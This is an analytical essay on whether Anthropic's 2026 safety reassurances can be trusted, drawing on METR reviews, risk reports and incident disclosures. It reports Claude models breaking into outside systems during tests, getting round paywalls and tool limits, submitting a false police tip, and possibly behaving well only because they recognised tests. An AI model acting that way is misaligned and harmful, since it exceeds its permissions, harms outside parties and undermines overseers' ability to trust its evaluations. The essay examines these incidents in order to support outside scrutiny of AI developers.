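The delay is moderate evidence of candour. Suppose a candid developer was twice as likely as an opportunistic one to accept the delay. An official who had been 30% sure that Anthropic was candid would then be about 46% sure. In the earlier example, 46% was barely enough for the official to accept a reassurance when the possible harm was 5 times the cost of withdrawing the model. When the harm was 20 times the cost, the official needed to be 93% sure. A much longer delay, or one that continued after a rival took the lead, would be stronger evidence and closer to the costly pause that Mowshowitz said would prove him wrong.

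### The dispute over Anthropic's record

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the center accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers wanted AI to advance faster and others wanted it to stop, so the signatures are better evidence of how widely people distrusted Anthropic than of their reasons.

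The AI researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), made a related argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. The leaders of AI companies admit a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, but justify building them by saying that someone else would do it less safely. Soares thought that anyone who accepts this reasoning has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company calling for a slowdown was also ahead of its competitors. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf did not think the industry should police itself.

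Amodei had given his fullest defence in October, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The argument began when an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices leaked (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Calvin thought the company's response to the backlash avoided the main issue, and he listed nine reasons to doubt it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets them out with Amodei's answers.

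| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that began before his call to slow down |
| Dropping the promise to pause; adding a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company | The company needs flexibility |
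| A letter to Congress that played down incidents involving Claude; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law | He took responsibility and agreed that the company could have handled these better |

Amodei answered by listing nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Anthropic had backed SB 53, California's AI safety law, applied strict biological filters, held back Mythos, published his June essay on regulation, clashed with the Pentagon, supported export controls, refused to sell to companies controlled from China, issued long safety reports, and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

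Some of these decisions are stronger evidence than others. An essay requires almost no sacrifice, and the reports took mainly staff time. The fight with the Pentagon is the most convincing, because Anthropic lost a large customer and made enemies of officials who could hurt it. Anthropic also gave up sales by turning away Chinese-controlled customers, a policy that not all of its rivals shared.

Mythos falls in between. According to Constantin, Amodei said that Anthropic had models of this class in February and did not release one generally until June, so it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By that account, Anthropic held back for about four months, rather than the nine weeks between announcement and release, although a shortage of computing power may mean that it gave up little in some of those months. The lead was worth something while it lasted, but by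 October Anthropic itself reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits.

Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions had been expensive but thought that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice. He and Calvin could grant all nine and keep their criticisms, because Calvin's strongest complaints are about speed, and a company can turn down a great deal of money for safety while spending far more building the technology it warns about.

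The letter to Congress matters more than most items on either list to an official weighing a claim of low risk. In it, Anthropic told legislators that a misconfiguration best explained the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, which meant legislators had received a reassurance about Claude's behaviour that the company no longer fully stood behind. Of the nine decisions on Amodei's list, only the published safety reports would help legislators check the next such reassurance.

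## Anthropic's risk reports, 2026: claims of low risk checked from outside

Under the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each one, it argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, checked several of these arguments in 2026 and published its findings.

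### How the argument works

In its risk reports, Anthropic starts with a way its models could cause a catastrophe. It breaks the claim that this risk is low into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, lists what could be wrong with the argument, and rates the overall risk. The August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) covers three dangers: models whose aims conflict with those of the people they work for, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

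The argument about conflicting aims, or *misalignment*, has eight main claims and mostly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Part of it covers severe *pervasive* misalignment, in which a model has badly wrong aims in nearly every situation and nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons to think this very unlikely, then argues that its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if it occurred.

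| Link in the chain | What someone outside Anthropic can check |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models suggests the problem is unlikely | Part of it. The public has used the released models, but only Anthropic sees how they behave inside the company |
| Experiments with training designed to go wrong suggest it is somewhat unlikely | Part of it. Other researchers can try similar experiments on models they can download |
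| The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it | Almost nothing, because Anthropic keeps the details private |
| Tests of the models' behaviour suggest it is unlikely | Some tests of Mythos 5, for organisations with access, and none of Model 2 |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe anyway | Very little, because the monitoring runs on Anthropic's own systems |
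| Anthropic has considered the right dangers | The reasoning, which anyone can criticise |

The conclusion that the risk is low depends mostly on the claim that the problem is very unlikely to exist. If "very unlikely" means 2%, and the safeguards would fail 40% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most 0.8%. An outsider who knows nothing about how Anthropic trained the models might reasonably say 10% instead of 2%, which raises the upper limit to 4%. Settling that disagreement would take evidence about the training, which the outsider lacks, and not just clearer writing.

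Anthropic lists four limitations of the argument. The models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some misalignment might appear only in situations that are hard to test. Some of these would weaken several parts of the argument at once. If models behave well partly because they recognise tests, then both the latest test results and the good record of earlier models are less reassuring, so Anthropic's four reasons give less support than four independent ones would. The company also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch mistakes but offers little reassurance to anyone who doubts Claude.

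In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. When it assessed Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors that it thought did not matter much yet, but that showed too little rigour for more capable models. It later raised the overall rating to low. A company that opportunistically called every flaw minor would not raise its own risk rating, so the change is some evidence of candour, though not strong evidence, because a rating of "low" still lets Anthropic carry on.

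The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another, more embarrassing admission in the August report. The classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were off for these chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. The February report came out during that period. Outsiders would not have learned from attacking the filters on the public product that the company had left them off elsewhere.

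Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed mistakes. The August report improved his opinion of the company, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Only someone with access to the company's records could check that assumption.

### METR on the February reports

Anthropic published a separate report in February on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR read an unredacted copy and, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk that the model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also thought that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

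METR's main disagreement was about the tests of the model's behaviour. It worried that the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so it suspected there was more. METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's agreement therefore rested partly on a record that Anthropic mostly didn't have when it wrote the report.

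Anthropic revised the report after receiving METR's comments. METR reviewed both the 11 February version and the 3 March revision, and recommended that readers refer to its review of the first. That was a good decision, because the corrections would otherwise have hidden how strong the argument was when Anthropic first asked people to believe it.

METR was harsher about the February risk report's section on automated research. In it, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the evidence adequately supported it.

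Some of that evidence came from a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because it had too few participants, overly coarse answer options, and badly framed questions. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial (2025), software developers felt faster with AI tools but took 19% longer to finish their work.

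Small surveys can easily miss a minority view. If 10% of a company's staff thought a model could do a researcher's job, a survey of 15 people would have about a 21% chance of including none of them. A single answer also matters more in a small survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

According to METR, Anthropic relied on private tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs that its work was speeding up, as well as on the survey. METR had seen some of this material through other projects but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

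METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. An official who asked only whether METR agreed would have missed that Anthropic, though right about the risk, had not given readers enough reason to believe its claim.

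METR also objected that Anthropic had mainly considered whether AI could fully automate research, when AI might speed research up a great deal before then. This objection soon became more important.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy was a doubling in the pace of progress.

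Anthropic sounded less sure in a private version of the report that it gave to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

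The public statement may well have been true, since someone who thinks the answer is 1.9, and probably a bit less, can honestly say that it is not yet 2. But a reader could not tell from "not yet by a factor of 2" whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97, and would probably not have guessed that the company thought it might already have passed the threshold. Anthropic chose wording that covered a wide range of possibilities, as a biased adviser does in Crawford and Sobel's model, and left out the doubt that it shared with METR.

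METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in R&D.

On the same day, METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that the pace was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, and METR thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.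 Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds broader and more certain than METR's estimate.

The estimate alone does not prove the August statement wrong, because it describes October and Anthropic was writing about models it had in mid-July. The two figures may also measure different things. If the pace of improvement doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.4 times the old rate, and AI would have sped it up by only about 43%. METR's review of the August report is better evidence of understatement, because METR examined the same models and Anthropic's own figures.

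METR had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. That makes its finding more convincing than the same finding from a group that had predicted it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review and wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

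People with only public information would have struggled to reach METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### The evidence readers could not see

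METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

That reason has some merit, although it also protects trade secrets. If the danger is that AI improves too fast, publishing methods that help every developer improve faster would add to it. But by the same reasoning, Anthropic's case for hiding evidence of acceleration grows stronger as that evidence gets better.

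METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when Anthropic redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. METR used this right to publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. In Milgrom's terms, readers know that something is missing, but they can't assume the worst, because a company with nothing alarming to hide would also want to keep its research methods from rivals.

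The redactions matter more because the evidence was unclear. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Other experts cannot examine the same evidence and argue for a different reading, as critics of the polyoma experiments could.

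### Claude on real websites

In October, Anthropic made a smaller reassurance that ran into a different problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of things that Claude had done on real websites without permission:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.
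- It got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic had told each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the ones it had reported during the summer.

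In the summer cases, Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. Representative Greg Casar wrote to ask about them, and a follow-up letter from his office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether it could now confirm that there were no others.

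Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material to share with METR. They included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then ran an initial check on about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

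The fourth case also affects how much weight to give the February reviews. METR had been partly reassured by weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. The January break-in happened in a test before the launch, so it does not contradict METR's statement. But it shows that an incident can go unnoticed for seven months because nobody has searched the right files. METR's involvement helped to correct the count even before METR had read the transcripts, because Anthropic had to gather them for an outside reviewer.

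More details of one of the October cases became public. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic's and the police's statements can both be true, since Anthropic was describing the harm and the police were describing the delay. As far as anyone has reported, the harm was tiny, but that was because the tip went to spam, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's safeguards. If a detective had taken the tip seriously, an innocent person might have been under suspicion for two months before Anthropic told anyone it was false.

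The two-month delay is also more useful than the harm for judging Anthropic's next reassurance. A single harmless outcome may be luck, but the delay shows roughly how long Anthropic's systems and staff took to catch and report this kind of mistake. An official would want to know how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed, to decide whether the company needs better monitoring or a reporting deadline. A company's assurance that its known incidents did little harm also depends on how well it looks for incidents.

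Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes a repeat less likely but presumably makes some tests less realistic. It also withheld the names of the affected organisations, saying that they had asked for this and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are sensible, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's description of the impact unless an affected organisation speaks publicly, as the Philadelphia police did.

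### Evaluators inside the companies

Six days after disclosing the website incidents, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun working inside the company. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members, with access similar to an employee's. They have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

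The change in METR's right to publish may matter more than the desks. The terms of two reviews show that Anthropic had much more control over what METR could say earlier in the autumn. OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | Who controls publication |
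|---|---|---|
| METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, September | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus ten business days with the model | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| METR's review of the August misalignment section, October | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Close to what an employee sees | METR publishes. Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
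| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More limited rights to publish |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | The assessors publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The misalignment review came out five days after the announcement, but METR had agreed to it under the older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. That is reassuring about this review, but readers cannot know from it whether a company with a veto would have let a damning review appear. Removing the veto therefore makes every later METR report more informative, including favourable ones.

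Delays can weaken a review almost as much as redactions. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models 16 weeks after the date the risk report covered, by which time the company had newer models. If OpenAI asks assessors to hold back a finding until after a launch, officials may get an honest assessment too late for the decision it could have informed. Assessors could refuse such a request, but those who want to keep working inside the company have some reason to agree.

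Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents evaluators as a substitute for publishing sensitive evidence, since they can see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. Donations fund METR, but AI companies give it free access to their models, which it needs for its work and could lose by falling out with them.

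This kind of access can reduce how much officials need to trust a developer. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements, and it found a difference that testing the public models could not have revealed. A developer that knows evaluators will compare the two also has a stronger reason to write the same thing in both places.

Outside checking helps less when the evaluator depends on the developer's own data. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from material that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Embedded evaluators can look further, but they can't find an incident that the company never recorded. In the earlier example, an independent test cut a distrustful official's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 24% to about 3%. If the tester instead repeats the developer's mistaken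 rating of "minor" half the time because both use the same data, a clean result cuts the estimate only to about 15%, well above the 5% threshold for withdrawal.

There is also some doubt about what evaluators should check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in September that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised safety claims that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an advanced AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accounting rules, but METR has to decide what counts as good evidence as well as whether Anthropic has it. Cotra therefore wanted companies to publish more of their evidence so that other researchers could help work out the standards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six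 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quoted Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

The comparison with bank examiners leaves out the examiners' legal powers. They work for a regulator that can demand records and order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement and can only publish. Government testers such as CAISI, which examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, are closer to bank examiners, though they too have relied largely on companies' cooperation. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress follow the journalist Kelsey Piper's advice and subpoena Anthropic for the evidence that METR saw but could not print.
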